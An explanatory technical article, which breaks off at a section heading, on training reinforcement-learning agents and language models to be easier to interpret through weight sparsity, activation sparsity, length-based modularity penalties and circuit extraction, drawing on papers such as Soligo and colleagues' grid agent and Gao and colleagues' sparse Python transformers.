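# Training reinforcement-learning agents to be easier to interpret: sparsity, modularity and bottlenecks

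## What it means to train an agent to be easier to interpret

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. At each step the agent receives an observation of its surroundings and chooses an action. The surroundings then change, and the agent receives a number called the reward. The function that maps observations to actions is the agent's policy, and the total reward the agent collects in one run of the task, or episode, is its return. Training adjusts the policy to raise the return.

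In much current work the policy is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple units joined by connections, each with an adjustable number called a weight. Training sets these weights. A trained policy can score very well even though an engineer has no idea how it picks its actions or when it will pick badly. One response is to change the training so that the policy is still a general neural network, but one that a person can analyze part by part. Sparsity penalties, penalties on long connections, clustering losses, routed gradients and information bottlenecks all aim at this.

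### A small agent on a grid

In *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025) trained an agent to reach a goal on a four-by-four grid with three moving obstacles. The agent observes only the coordinates of the goal and the obstacles relative to itself, and it can move left, right, up or down. An episode ends when the agent reaches the goal, hits an obstacle or has taken 100 steps. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 and everything else gives 0, so the average return equals the success rate. In a related task, the grid holds two keys and the agent must go to the correct one.

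Training uses two networks. The actor is the policy, which takes in coordinates and outputs a probability for each move. The critic takes in the same coordinates and estimates the future return. It helps train the actor and isn't used to choose moves after training. Each network is tiny, with two hidden layers of 32 units, but has 1,024 weights between those two layers alone.

The training method is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017). It is a policy-gradient method, which means it shifts the actor's weights to make better-than-expected actions more probable. First the current policy runs in 16 copies of the grid for 128 steps each. The program then computes an advantage A for each action by adding the rewards that followed to the critic's estimate for the point where the recording stopped, and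 subtracting the critic's estimate from before the action. Later rewards count for slightly less. Several rounds of weight updates on the same recording then raise the probability of actions with positive advantage and lower the rest. Repeated updates can change the policy too much, so PPO tracks the ratio r of an action's new probability to its old one and maximises the average of min(r·A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A), with ε often set to 0.2. At that setting, if a good action started at a probability of 0.25, raising it past 0.30 brings no further gain in that round. On seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that random behaviour gets 0 and the best run gets 1, Schulman and colleagues measured an average of 0.82 with clipping and −0.39 with neither clipping nor any substitute. After the updates, the program discards the recording and makes a new one.

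That objective has no term for the actor's internal structure. A regulariser adds one by penalising some property of the network. Training then maximises J(θ) − λR(θ), where θ is the weights, J is the PPO objective, R measures the unwanted property and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The simplest choice of R is the sum of the weights' absolute values, which pushes weights that contribute little towards zero. Soligo and colleagues used a variant that penalises long connections more heavily, and applied it only to the actor because they wanted to understand how the agent makes decisions.

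Ablation means disabling part of a network after training to see which behaviour changes. Soligo and colleagues did this crudely, by overwriting all the parameters in a group of units with −50. A gentler version freezes each unit at its average activity.

### Three routes to a readable policy

The oldest approach is to build the policy from readable parts. A decision tree for the grid might check whether the goal lies to the left, then whether an obstacle is in the way, and so on until it reaches a move. Saulières (2025), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, lists 54 works whose policies take a readable form, such as rules, trees, graphs, equations or programs. Another 34 train an ordinary policy first and then fit a readable imitation to it. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) does this by converting a neural actor into a tree and then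 trimming the tree. An older survey with the same main title as Saulières's, *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022), notes that such a tree explains the approximation and not the original policy. This limitation doesn't apply if the engineer deploys the tree instead of the network.

Policies of this kind can be very short. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, give one for a classic exercise in which an underpowered car must climb a hill. The policy computes three weighted sums of the car's position and speed, and the largest sum determines the action. They fitted about 40,000 small policies to imitate trained experts and found that no class of policy gave the best trade-off between readability and return on every task. Small networks tended to do best on simple control problems,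 and trees on Atari games where the objects were already identified. Soligo and colleagues argue that a tree with too many nodes may be no easier to read than a network with too many units.

Post-hoc interpretability instead leaves training unchanged and analyses the resulting network, for instance with a probe (a small classifier that tries to read some fact off the network's internal activity) or with ablation. It doesn't reduce the agent's performance, and it has had real successes on agents. The standing concern is faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation describes the computation the network performs. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) points out that an accurate probe shows that information is present, but not that the network uses it. The paper comes from Guide Labs, a company whose own model takes the rival approach, but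 its point about probes is sound. Ablation partly addresses this concern because it directly tests whether the network uses the information.

Between these lies the middle path, an ordinary network trained under pressure to be readable.

| | Readable parts | Analysis after ordinary training | Pressure during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form of the policy | Tree, rules, equation or program | Any network | Any network |
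| What training optimises | Return, or agreement with an expert | Return | Return minus a penalty, or return under a limit |
| Who supplies the meanings | The designer, beforehand | The analyst, afterwards | Usually the analyst, afterwards |
| Typical failure | The policy is too weak, or too big to read | The explanation misses the computation | Return drops, or the order is only on the surface |

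The middle path leaves the reward, the observations and the basic learning algorithm unchanged. It also leaves open how many groups of units form, which inputs each group uses and what each group does. In the grid agent, nobody specified that separate groups should handle horizontal and vertical movement. The method constrains how the network may arrange its weights or, in the case of a bottleneck, how much information may pass from observation to action. A penalty makes this a soft constraint. The network can still represent every function it could before, and a connection tends to survive if removing it would hurt the objective more than the saved penalty would help. A hard limit reduces the set of functions the network can represent. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained language models on Python code and set all but the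 largest weights to zero after each update, eventually leaving only about one in a thousand in the sparsest models. A network of that size cannot represent a function that needs more connections than remain.

Researchers still have to analyze an agent that was trained to be easier to interpret. A sparse actor, for example, is still a set of weights, and they have to find the groups in it and work out what they do, using many of the same tools as post-hoc analysis.

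Some methods are borderline cases. The best known is the concept bottleneck, an added layer whose units must match concepts that a person has named. For the grid agent, these might be "goal to the left" and "obstacle directly above", and the agent would choose its move from them alone. The network before that layer is ordinary, but the designer chooses the concepts and must supply labels for them, as with a tree. Hybrid versions add a side channel for whatever the named concepts leave out, so part of the decision may bypass them. Madsen and colleagues' language model has such a layer just before its output, with a library of over 33,000 concepts and an explicit remainder for everything else. Codebooks are nearer the middle path because they force internal activity into combinations of patterns from a learned list, and no one labels the patterns in advance. Gradient routing also keeps the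 network ordinary, but a person assigns jobs to parts of it beforehand by deciding which training data may update which weights.

Papers classify interpretability methods in different ways. Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, call a method intrinsic if the model computes its output through readable components, so that changing them changes the output. This definition covers both concept layers and sparsity penalties, although the survey puts sparsity inside standard architectures under a separate heading. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) instead groups work by whether it happens before, during or after training. Neither scheme makes a distinction that matters for agents, between a policy that is readable on sight and one that has only become easier to analyse.

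### Three senses of "interpretable"

In one sense, a policy is interpretable if a person can predict its output. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, calls the strict version simulatability: someone with the input and the parameters can step through every calculation in reasonable time. This could apply to the whole model or to a single decision, and the two can differ widely, since a tree with thousands of nodes may need only a dozen comparisons to reach an action. Lipton concludes that a deep tree can be less transparent than a compact network. Kohler and colleagues measured simulatability for both whole policies and single decisions without human subjects. They rewrote each policy as plain step-by-step code, then counted its bytes and timed one decision. A looser definition, quoted in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), requires only that a user can predict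 the result correctly and efficiently. By that standard, the grid agent is probably partly interpretable even to someone who hasn't examined its internals, because a spectator would guess that it heads for the goal.

Lipton's decomposability is a separate property, which requires each input, parameter and calculation to have an intuitive explanation. An agent therefore lacks it if its inputs mean nothing to a person. The grid agent meets this requirement because its inputs are coordinates, but an agent fed raw pixels would have more difficulty. Researchers differ on how small a meaningful part can be. Soligo and colleagues doubt that single units mean much alone and look for meaning in groups. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that in language models with most weights at zero, a substantial fraction of the remaining weights can be explained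 individually, far more than in dense models.

In the most demanding sense, an agent is easier to interpret if a person can change something inside the policy and know beforehand what will happen. Madsen and colleagues require that the change in output implied by the explanation, computed without running the altered network, match the actual change within a stated tolerance. They also require the intervention to be of a kind that training covered, because otherwise the test measures how the network extrapolates. In one of the grid agent's networks for the key task, disabling a single group of units cut up-and-down moves by 95%, much as the wiring diagram would suggest. However, this meant setting a block of parameters to −50, which is far from anything the network met in training and so falls short of Madsen and colleagues' second requirement.

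In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) propose judging interpretability research by the decisions it makes possible. Soligo and colleagues give a small example of such a decision. Their sparse policy for the video game Pong kept strong connections to the opponent's paddle, whose position happens to track the ball. When they removed that input and retrained the policy, it performed almost as well.

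An agent can be interpretable in one of these senses but not another. The clearest example is concept leakage, where a unit labelled "sports" also carries information about gender. A person can calculate exactly how turning the unit down will change the output and still be wrong about what the unit means. Anyone who claims that a penalty made an agent "more interpretable" should therefore say which sense the experiment tested.

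### The case for the middle path

The argument for training under pressure has four premises, and it needs all of them.

The case for training agents to be easier to interpret starts from the claim that ordinary training doesn't reward readable networks. PPO treats two actors the same if they assign the same probabilities to the same moves, even if one is much easier to read. Madsen and colleagues make a parallel claim about language models. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues cite superposition as a suspected reason networks are hard to read, since a dense network may approximate a much larger sparse one by packing many features into shared units. Readable structure could still develop without being rewarded. *RouterInterp* (2026) notes that one might expect networks that generalise well to be modular anyway, but that attempts to find such modularity have proved difficult, partly because we don't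 know what form it would take. The successes described under "Comparison with analysing ordinary agents" are the main evidence on how much readable structure ordinary training produces.

Training for interpretability also requires that many different networks reach similar return, or there would be nothing to choose between. Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025), in *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, tested something close to this with a simulated taxi that must complete five jobs without running out of fuel. They trained 100 small networks from different random starting points to imitate an optimal policy, rather than by reinforcement learning. A model checker, which computes every reachable outcome exactly, showed that 82 of them behaved identically. Yet the networks differed in which inputs most affected their outputs. Fuel was the second most influential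 input in some, and the taxi's x coordinate was in others. When five of the policies that had behaved identically were tested on seven jobs, one always finished, two never did, and two fell in between. Input rankings are a coarse measure of what happens inside a network, and the longer task leads into states where the policies never had to agree. The results are therefore only suggestive about mechanisms, but they are firmer evidence that policies with equal return can differ in ways that matter. For language models, *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) compares models trained to have the same quirk at matched strength, and finds that how easily analysts' tools detect the quirk varies widely with the training method.

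A mild penalty must then be able to select a readable network from many that perform equally well. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) describes modular solutions as a vanishingly small part of all the solutions to a modular problem, and reports that a regulariser modelled on noise in the brain drives networks into that part. If the penalty has to be strong, it starts to reduce return in exchange for a more readable structure. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues find such a trade-off in language models of a fixed size. "Forcing most weights to zero" and "Penalties that favour modules" cover what these penalties can produce, and "The cost in performance and compute" covers how they affect performance and compute.

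A readable form is of little use unless it shows the agent's real computation. *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026) observes that a network can consist of modules and still hold its information in a redundant or entangled way, so modules with separate wiring may not have separate functions. Showing that they do requires interventions. Researchers can disable a group of units and check that one behaviour disappears while the others remain, or remove everything except a proposed circuit (a small set of units and connections said to carry out one behaviour) and check that the behaviour survives. The sections "Structure in the wiring and structure in the function" and "Whether an extracted circuit is the mechanism in use" discuss these tests.

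## Forcing most weights to zero

A unit with three inputs is easier to explain than one with three thousand, which is reason enough to train networks with fewer connections. But most researchers who do so want, more specifically, to stop single units from serving several unrelated functions.

### Why units end up with several jobs

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed how this can happen in very small networks trained on made-up data. In the paper, a feature is roughly a property of the input that a network represents, which for the grid agent might be "obstacle directly above". One network had to squeeze five features into two numbers and then recover all five. When the features were active most of the time, the network represented only the two most important ones. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, it represented all five, as directions pointing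 to the corners of a pentagon. Elhage and colleagues use "superposition" to mean that a network represents more features than it has dimensions.

The features then interfere with each other. Neighbouring corners of a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so when one feature is active at strength 1, its two neighbours each appear to be active at 0.31 (the cosine of 72 degrees) and the two far corners at −0.81. The network can set negative readings to zero and subtract a small constant from the rest, which removes most of the false signal if only one feature is active. If several are active together, the errors add up, so superposition is worthwhile when features are rare. Larger layers can fit many more features, because the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Elhage and colleagues suggest that ordinary networks may be noisy simulations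 of much larger sparse ones, but say it is very unclear how far results from toy networks carry over.

Superposition makes a policy harder to analyse because a unit may have no single meaning, and ablating it disturbs several features at once. Limiting the number of connections should discourage superposition. Suppose ten units jointly represent "obstacle directly above" and five later units depend on that feature. Connecting each of the five to all ten takes 50 connections, whereas five are enough if a single unit represents the feature. This only works if there are enough units for each feature to have its own. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) accordingly describes networks with many more neurons than usual but only a few dozen connections for each.

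### Three ways to remove connections

The simplest regulariser is the L1 penalty, the sum of the weights' absolute values. It pushes every weight towards zero with the same strength, whatever the weight's size.

The L1 penalty depends only on the total size of the weights, though, not on how that total is divided among them. Suppose two hidden units in the grid agent's actor always carry the same signal, and the output for "move up" needs twice that signal. The network can use two connections of weight 1 or one of weight 2, and the agent will behave identically. The L1 penalty is 2 in both cases, so it doesn't favour the simpler wiring. Soligo and colleagues therefore use a logarithmic penalty, which adds log(1 + |w|) for each weight. The penalty is then 2 × 0.69 = 1.39 for two weights of 1, and 1.10 for one weight of 2.

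| Rule | Two weights of 1 | One weight of 2 | Wiring it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of squares | 2 | 4 | Two connections |
| L1 | 2 | 2 | Neither |
| Logarithmic | 1.39 | 1.10 | One connection |
| Top-k (below) | 2 places used | 1 place used | One connection |

The logarithmic penalty does this because its pressure on a weight is proportional to 1/(1 + |w|), which shrinks as the weight grows. At a weight of 2, the pressure is a third of what it is near zero. The penalty therefore removes small weights while leaving large ones roughly as large as the task needs. The idea comes from signal processing, where *Enhancing Sparsity by Reweighted L1 Minimization* (2007) describes a log-sum penalty as closer than L1 to counting the nonzero entries. Its drawback there is that the optimisation may settle in a local minimum, but this matters less for a neural network, whose training objective has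 many local minima anyway.

Penalties tend to leave some weights tiny but not zero. Soligo and colleagues therefore delete every weight smaller than 1% of the largest in its layer, then train further without the penalty.

Top-k sparsity, the hard limit that Gao and colleagues used, keeps only the k weights with the largest absolute values in each matrix after an update and sets the rest to zero. A zeroed weight can return, because training still computes updates for it, and a large enough update can make it larger in absolute value than the smallest weight kept. The engineer chooses how many weights to keep and then finds out how that affects performance, whereas with a penalty they choose its strength, λ, and find out afterwards how many weights remain.

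The top-k rule can remove far too many weights from a small network. Keeping one weight in a thousand would leave the grid agent's actor with a single connection between its two hidden layers. The best evidence on extreme sparsity therefore comes from much wider networks, which are language models rather than reinforcement-learning agents.

### Sparse language models trained on Python

Gao and colleagues trained transformers, which predict the next token (a short piece of text) from the tokens before it. A transformer alternates between attention heads, which copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, and blocks of ordinary neurons. Both read from and write to a shared set of channels. Most of these models had eight layers and 2,048 channels, and they learned from Python code written by larger language models.

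Training began with all weights available, and the share allowed to be nonzero then fell steadily, usually over the first half of the run, to about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models. A milder rule allowed only a quarter of the units to be active at once. A table of which token tends to follow which stayed dense, because its meaning is obvious and it means the sparse weights don't have to store such pairs. Gao and colleagues also tried a smooth approximation to the count of nonzero weights, which can be used as an ordinary penalty. On a small language task, it gave slightly worse predictions than top-k at every level of sparsity.

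To measure interpretability, the researchers wrote 20 tasks in which the model must choose between two possible next tokens. In one, it must close a string with a single or double quotation mark to match the one that opened it. In another, it must recall whether a variable holds a set or a string. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could still perform it. They attached an on/off switch to every node, meaning a neuron, an attention channel, or a point where a layer reads from or writes to a shared channel. They then trained only the switches, rewarding low error on the task and few active nodes. Nodes that were off stayed frozen at their average activity over the training text (mean ablation). The size of a circuit is the number of connections left between its nodes.

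Circuits from a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than circuits from a dense model that predicted the training text equally well. This held across the range of accuracy required of the circuits. In the reverse test, disabling the circuit and leaving the rest of the network alone made performance on the tasks collapse. The circuits were therefore both sufficient and necessary by this measure, although the measure has critics, whose arguments are covered in "Whether an extracted circuit is the mechanism in use".

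Small circuits could still be unreadable, so Gao and colleagues worked through three by hand, spending about a day on each. The simplest, which closes strings with the matching quotation mark, has 12 nodes and 9 connections. Two neurons in the first layer respond to the opening mark. One is positive for either kind of mark, so it detects quotation marks in general, while the other is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. In layer 10, an attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal to the end of the string, where it determines the closing mark. The two neurons and two attention channels have only 41 connections to the whole network, 9 of which belong to this circuit, so a person might be able to trace it without knowing the task in advance. Only some of its nodes keep the same meaning across all the training text.

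The second circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two, which depends on whether it is nested inside another list. One channel of an attention head detects opening brackets, and the head averages that signal over all the preceding tokens. The model uses this average as a measure of nesting depth. A later head compares the depth with a threshold and makes the model output two closing brackets if the depth exceeds it.

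Because an average is an unreliable way to count brackets, Gao and colleagues could predict two mistakes. First, a stray opening bracket earlier in the text should make the model treat a flat list as nested. When they put one in a code comment, the model did close a flat list with two brackets. Second, the model should treat a very long nested list as flat, because the extra tokens lower the average. Two opening brackets among 20 tokens give an average of 0.1, but among 200 tokens they give 0.01, which is lower than a short flat list would produce. The unpruned model failed on long lists as predicted, and so did dense models of similar ability.

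This is some of the best evidence that sparsity makes a network easier to understand in the demanding sense, because a person who had read the circuit could predict what would happen on new inputs. The circuit is a little messier than the diagram suggests. Its six channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the simplified account omits other neurons and attention channels that have another 1,217 connections. Gao and colleagues also removed some redundant parts by hand and rescaled others to compensate.

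The researchers only partly understood the third circuit, which tracks a variable's type. It copies the variable's name to the place that defines its type, then uses the name to look up the type later. They had picked all three circuits because they seemed simple, so the circuits show what sparse training can produce but are little evidence of what it typically produces. On more complex tasks, concepts were often still spread over several nodes that also did other things.

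### What sparsity costs and what width buys back

When the total number of weights was fixed, setting more of them to zero made the circuits smaller but the model's predictions worse. Gao and colleagues got both smaller circuits and better predictions by widening the network while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same. A wider network has more possible positions for the same number of connections, and fewer connections per unit. Training on more text also improved predictions but generally made the circuits larger.

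Another measure of readability got worse as more weights were set to zero in networks of a given total size. The measure tests how well a unit's activity can be replaced with two fixed levels, one for yes and one for no, which should do little harm if the unit carries a plain yes-or-no fact. Extreme sparsity may therefore push information into the strength of a unit's activity, as in the bracket circuit, where one channel's strength represents the depth of nesting. That would leave a reader with fewer connections to follow but more to explain about each unit.

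Gao and colleagues could not scale their models past tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping them interpretable. A year later, the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still lists this as an open difficulty, along with the large amount of extra computing sparse training needs. Small control policies are far below that limit, so scale is less of an obstacle for them than for language models. However, there is little evidence on whether sparsity makes them easier to interpret, because researchers who have trained sparse networks by reinforcement learning have mostly done so to improve performance, as "The cost in performance and compute" describes.

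One experiment combines top-k sparsity with reinforcement learning, although in a language model. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) reports on transformers with about 416 million parameters, trained to predict steps in computer-checked proofs, some with supervised learning and some with reinforcement learning. Between 25% and 90% of their weights were zero, which is much less sparse than 99.9%. The paper cautions that claims about circuits depend on what is extracted and how it is compared.

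### Explaining one weight at a time

If sparsity gives each part of a network one job, researchers should be able to pick a nonzero weight at random and say what it is for. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tested a version of this in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, sampling nonzero weights from the neuron blocks of four language models. The two sparse models were one of the Python models from Gao and colleagues and a model trained on simple stories, with about 98% of its weights at zero. The two dense models were a counterpart of the story model with the same architecture and Pythia-70m, a small general-purpose model.

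Each weight was set to zero in turn to find where in a body of text the model's predictions changed most. Another language model looked at those places and wrote up to 100 candidate rules for when that weight matters, each as a short piece of Python. One rule was that the current token is "import" or "from".

To score a rule, they removed the weight, then restored it only where the rule applied and, separately, only where it didn't. Suppose the first restoration recovers 80% of the lost accuracy and the second recovers 10%. The score is the smaller of 0.8 and 1 − 0.1, which is 0.8, and the pass mark was 0.75. They disqualified any rule that applied to more than half of the text, because a rule that always applies would get a perfect score without showing where the weight matters. They then tested the best rule on ten new stretches of text and counted the weight as explained only if the rule's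 average score passed reliably.

| Model | Rule tested on the text it came from | Rule tested reliably on fresh text |
|---|---|---|
| Python model, sparse | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Story model, sparse | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Story model, dense | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0% | 0.4% |

The two story models make the fairest comparison because they share an architecture and training text. Between them, sparsity raised the share of explained weights about sixfold. Without the fresh text, dense models seem to have many more explainable weights than they do, as the first column shows. Replacing the language model that wrote the rules changed the percentages by up to 30 points in the less strict test, but the order of the four models stayed the same.

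Even so, about 85% of the surviving weights in the best model had no reliable rule. Some of these probably have a role that a short rule about neighbouring tokens can't express, and others have effects too small to measure. About a quarter of the weights with large effects in the sparse models had one. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also point out that their rules describe when a weight matters but not what it computes. An equivalent study of a policy would identify the game states in which a weight changes the agent's action. That might be easier for the grid agent, whose inputs are a few coordinates.

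### Limiting how many units are active

A network can also be made sparse by limiting how many units are active at a time, rather than how many connections each unit has. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) does this in a five-layer language model trained on children's stories. Each of the model's neuron blocks has 8,192 neurons, and for each token only the 8 most active pass anything on. Like Gao and colleagues, it uses a top-k rule, but it applies the rule to activity and leaves the weights dense.

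The researchers tested 100 neurons by having a language model describe each one from the text that activated it most, then use the description to predict which of 20 new examples would activate it. Guessing would score 0.5. The sparse model scored 0.866, against 0.605 for a dense model that predicted text equally well. A dense model with as many neurons as the sparse one scored only 0.667, so the extra neurons explain little of the gain. The researchers also looked for circuits behind 15 individual predictions. In 14 cases, a circuit of 50 neurons or fewer preserved at least 95% of the probability the model gave to its chosen word, and the median circuit had 12 neurons.

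Widening the block again made up for sparsity. In a fit to 35 models with different widths and limits on active neurons, cutting the number of active neurons from 64 to 8 worsened predictions, and a block about 2.3 times wider would offset this. All 35 models used the same random starting point, so it isn't clear how much the fit would change in another set of runs.

Korznikov and colleagues used the same model to observe superposition. They trained a dense block with 1,024 neurons to imitate one of the sparse blocks, which has eight times as many. Each dense neuron came to correspond to roughly 150 sparse ones. One dense neuron responded to a mixture including body parts following "own", verbs following "they" and expressions of time following "upon". Elhage and colleagues had proposed that dense networks approximate larger sparse ones, and this dense network did so with features from real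 text. Because the experiment forced the compression, it shows what superposition looks like but doesn't establish that ordinary training produces it to the same degree.

### Starting from a model that already exists

All of these models were trained under the constraint from the beginning, so they don't help someone who wants to understand a network that is already trained. Gao and colleagues made a first attempt at explaining existing networks with what they call bridges. They trained a sparse model alongside a fixed dense one, with a pair of translators at each layer to convert each model's activity into the other's. Extra terms in the objective rewarded accurate translation and good predictions from hybrids that ran partly on one model and partly on the other.

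A person can then find a readable unit in the sparse model, change it, and transfer the change to the dense one. In one trial, changing the sparse model's unit for quotation mark type this way made the dense model much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A second trial, on whether a line of code should end with a colon, also worked but had a weaker effect. Both trials used hand-picked units in small four-layer models, and Gao and colleagues call the results preliminary.

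*Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) avoids the second model by approximating each weight matrix of a trained network as the product of two sparse matrices. This creates a new layer of units between them, each with few connections on either side. The researchers did this to all 48 attention and neuron matrices in GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, and then retrained the surviving values. The result had 26.8 million nonzero weights and a prediction loss of 3.44. A model trained sparse from the start with about the same number of nonzero weights reached 3.45, but needed roughly 140 times as much text. That comparison excludes the text originally used to train GPT-2, which is reasonable for someone who already has the model. Only about 68% of the weights were zero in either case, so the result is weak evidence about the extreme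 sparsity behind the string-closing circuit.

Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, change the trained model itself, making its attention sparse instead of its weights. An attention edge is a link along which a head passes information from one token to another. Their method gives every possible edge a gate that is either open or shut, then trains the model further to reduce the expected number of open gates while keeping the prediction loss below a chosen target. Training automatically shifts emphasis toward accuracy when the loss rises above the target and toward closing gates when it falls below.

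They applied this to GPT-2 and to OLMo-7B, which has seven billion parameters. GPT-2's loss rose from 3.48 to about 3.50 with only 0.22% of its attention edges still in use, and OLMo's rose from 2.25 to about 2.29 with 0.44% in use. On a set of standard tasks, the sparse models needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer attention heads than the originals to account for 90% of the model's preference for the right answer, and 5.4 to 97 times fewer edges. In one task, where GPT-2 has to continue a repeated string of letters, the number of heads needed fell from 61 to 9. The neuron blocks were as dense as before, so the method simplifies the routes that information takes through the model more than the processing along those routes.

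Draye and colleagues suggest trying the same approach during reinforcement learning. For an agent, the natural version would remove as many connections as possible during training without letting the return fall below a set minimum, so the engineer decides in advance how much performance to give up.

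## Penalties that favour modules

A network can have very few connections and still be hard to divide into parts. If each input and hidden unit in the grid agent's actor kept only three outgoing connections, placed at random, a signal from one input could reach three units in the first hidden layer, up to nine in the second and very likely all four moves. Explaining one move would still mean tracing much of the network. The L1 penalty, the logarithmic penalty and top-k don't discourage this, because they treat a connection between two groups of units the same as one within a group.

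In *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021), Filan, Casper and colleagues measured how easily trained image classifiers divide into groups of neurons that are strongly connected internally and weakly connected to each other. When they removed 90% of the weights from simple fully connected networks, most became easier to divide than before training. The exception was the set trained with an L1 penalty. An earlier paper, *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), trained networks on random images with random labels. Removing weights made these networks easier to divide, but no easier than random networks with the same distribution of weights. So sparse networks are sometimes modular, but sparsity doesn't reliably produce modules.

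To encourage modules, researchers have added penalties that depend on where a connection runs. Some penalise longer connections more, and others penalise connections between different groups of neurons. Nearly all the evidence comes from networks trained on labelled examples, not by reinforcement learning.

### Charging for length

*Seeing is Believing* (Liu, Gan and Tegmark, 2023) introduced brain-inspired modular training. Most of the brain's wiring is short, possibly because long nerve fibres use energy and space and delay signals. In an ordinary artificial network, the units don't have positions, so the connections have no length to keep short. Shuffling the units of a layer along with their connections changes neither the network's output nor its L1 penalty.

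The method starts by giving every unit a position in a plane. Each layer is a horizontal row of width A, with its units evenly spaced, and the rows are a distance y* apart. The length d of a connection is the horizontal distance between its two units plus y*. Training then minimises

ℓ = ℓ_pred + λ(Σ d·|w| + Σ y*·|b|),

where ℓ_pred is the prediction error, w runs over the weights, b runs over the biases (a constant that each unit adds to its input) and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If A is 0, every connection has the same length and the penalty becomes ordinary L1.

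Liu and colleagues used A = 2 and y* = 0.5 for several tasks. With these values, a connection straight down to the next row has length 0.5, while one that also crosses the full width has length 2.5. At a weight of 0.8, the penalties before multiplying by λ are 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 for the short connection and 0.8 × 2.5 = 2.0 for the long one. The long connection therefore has to reduce the prediction error five times as much per unit of weight to offset its penalty. For simple formulas, Liu and colleagues set y* to 0.1, which raises the ratio to 21.

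Gradual weight updates can get stuck with a bad layout. Suppose a useful unit sits at the far right of its row, but the units it takes input from and sends output to are at the far left. If it has one incoming and one outgoing weight of 1, they add 2.5 + 2.5 = 5 to the wiring penalty. At the left end of the row they would add only 1, but gradual updates could move the unit there only by weakening two useful connections while growing replacements elsewhere. Every 200 steps, the program therefore tries swapping the most important units, those with the largest total weight in and out, with others in the same row, and makes the swap that reduces the penalty most. All of a unit's connections move with it, so the network still computes the same function.

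Liu and colleagues compared combinations of L1, the length penalty and the swaps on a task with four inputs and two outputs, x₁x₄ + x₂x₃ and x₁x₄ − x₂x₃. L1 alone gave a fairly sparse network with no visible modules. The full method gave two parallel modules, and its error was lower than with L1 alone but slightly higher than with no penalty. Leaving out either the length penalty or the swaps gave results in between.

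Short connections don't guarantee modules, though. A network in which every unit connects only to its near neighbours can still be one continuous sheet with no boundaries. Whether it splits into modules depends on the task, and Liu and colleagues chose formulas that can be split into parts.

### What the short wiring revealed

In one formula task, the first output depended only on inputs 2 and 4 and the second only on inputs 1 and 3, and the trained network split into two halves with no connections between them. In another, the outputs were x₁², x₁² + x₂² and x₁² + x₂² + x₃², and one layer ended up with three active units, one for each square. A third network was trained to compute the distance √((x₁ − x₂)² + (x₃ − x₄)²). It passed everything through a single unit whose activity closely tracked the quantity under the square root.

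These networks are small enough for a person to write out as equations. Liu and colleagues did this for a classifier trained on the "two moons" task, which is to separate two interlocking crescents of points. After training, the classifier had six useful hidden units, and setting any one of its remaining weights to zero caused mistakes.

For MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, the units were arranged in three dimensions so that the image could keep its two-dimensional layout. The network dropped its connections to pixels at the edge of the image, which are always blank. Swapping units moved the outputs for 1 and 7 next to each other, probably because the digits look alike. Most weights in the middle layer were negative and most in the last layer were positive, which suggests that the network recognises a digit partly by the absence of patterns that would rule it out.

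| Task | Measure | Ordinary training | Brain-inspired modular training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula with independent parts | Error | 0.0058 | 0.0074 |
| Formula with shared squares | Error | 0.000011 | 0.000085 |
| Distance formula | Error | 0.00012 | 0.0013 |
| Two moons | Accuracy | 100% | 100% |
| Addition modulo 59 | Accuracy | 100% | 100% |
| Combining reorderings of four objects | Accuracy | 100% | 100% |
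| Inferring a slope from one example (small transformer) | Error | 0.000072 | 0.00018 |
| MNIST digits | Accuracy | 98.5% | 98.0% |

Liu and colleagues describe the loss in performance as zero or modest. That is fair for the classifiers, but the error on the distance formula rose about elevenfold, and the increase looks modest only because the error was tiny to begin with. Performance could drop more on tasks that need precise numerical outputs than on tasks that need only the right choice among a few options.

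A tidy network can still be easy to misinterpret, as the reordering task shows. There are 24 ways to reorder four objects, and each can be represented as a 3 × 3 matrix, which has nine entries. The trained network represented the reorderings with exactly nine active units, but these weren't simply the matrix entries. The best linear conversion Liu and colleagues found between the matrices and the units left 56% of the units' squared activity unexplained. One unit tracked whether a reordering is odd or even, a known mathematical property, and the rest had a structure related to the theory.

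### Removing one of three modules

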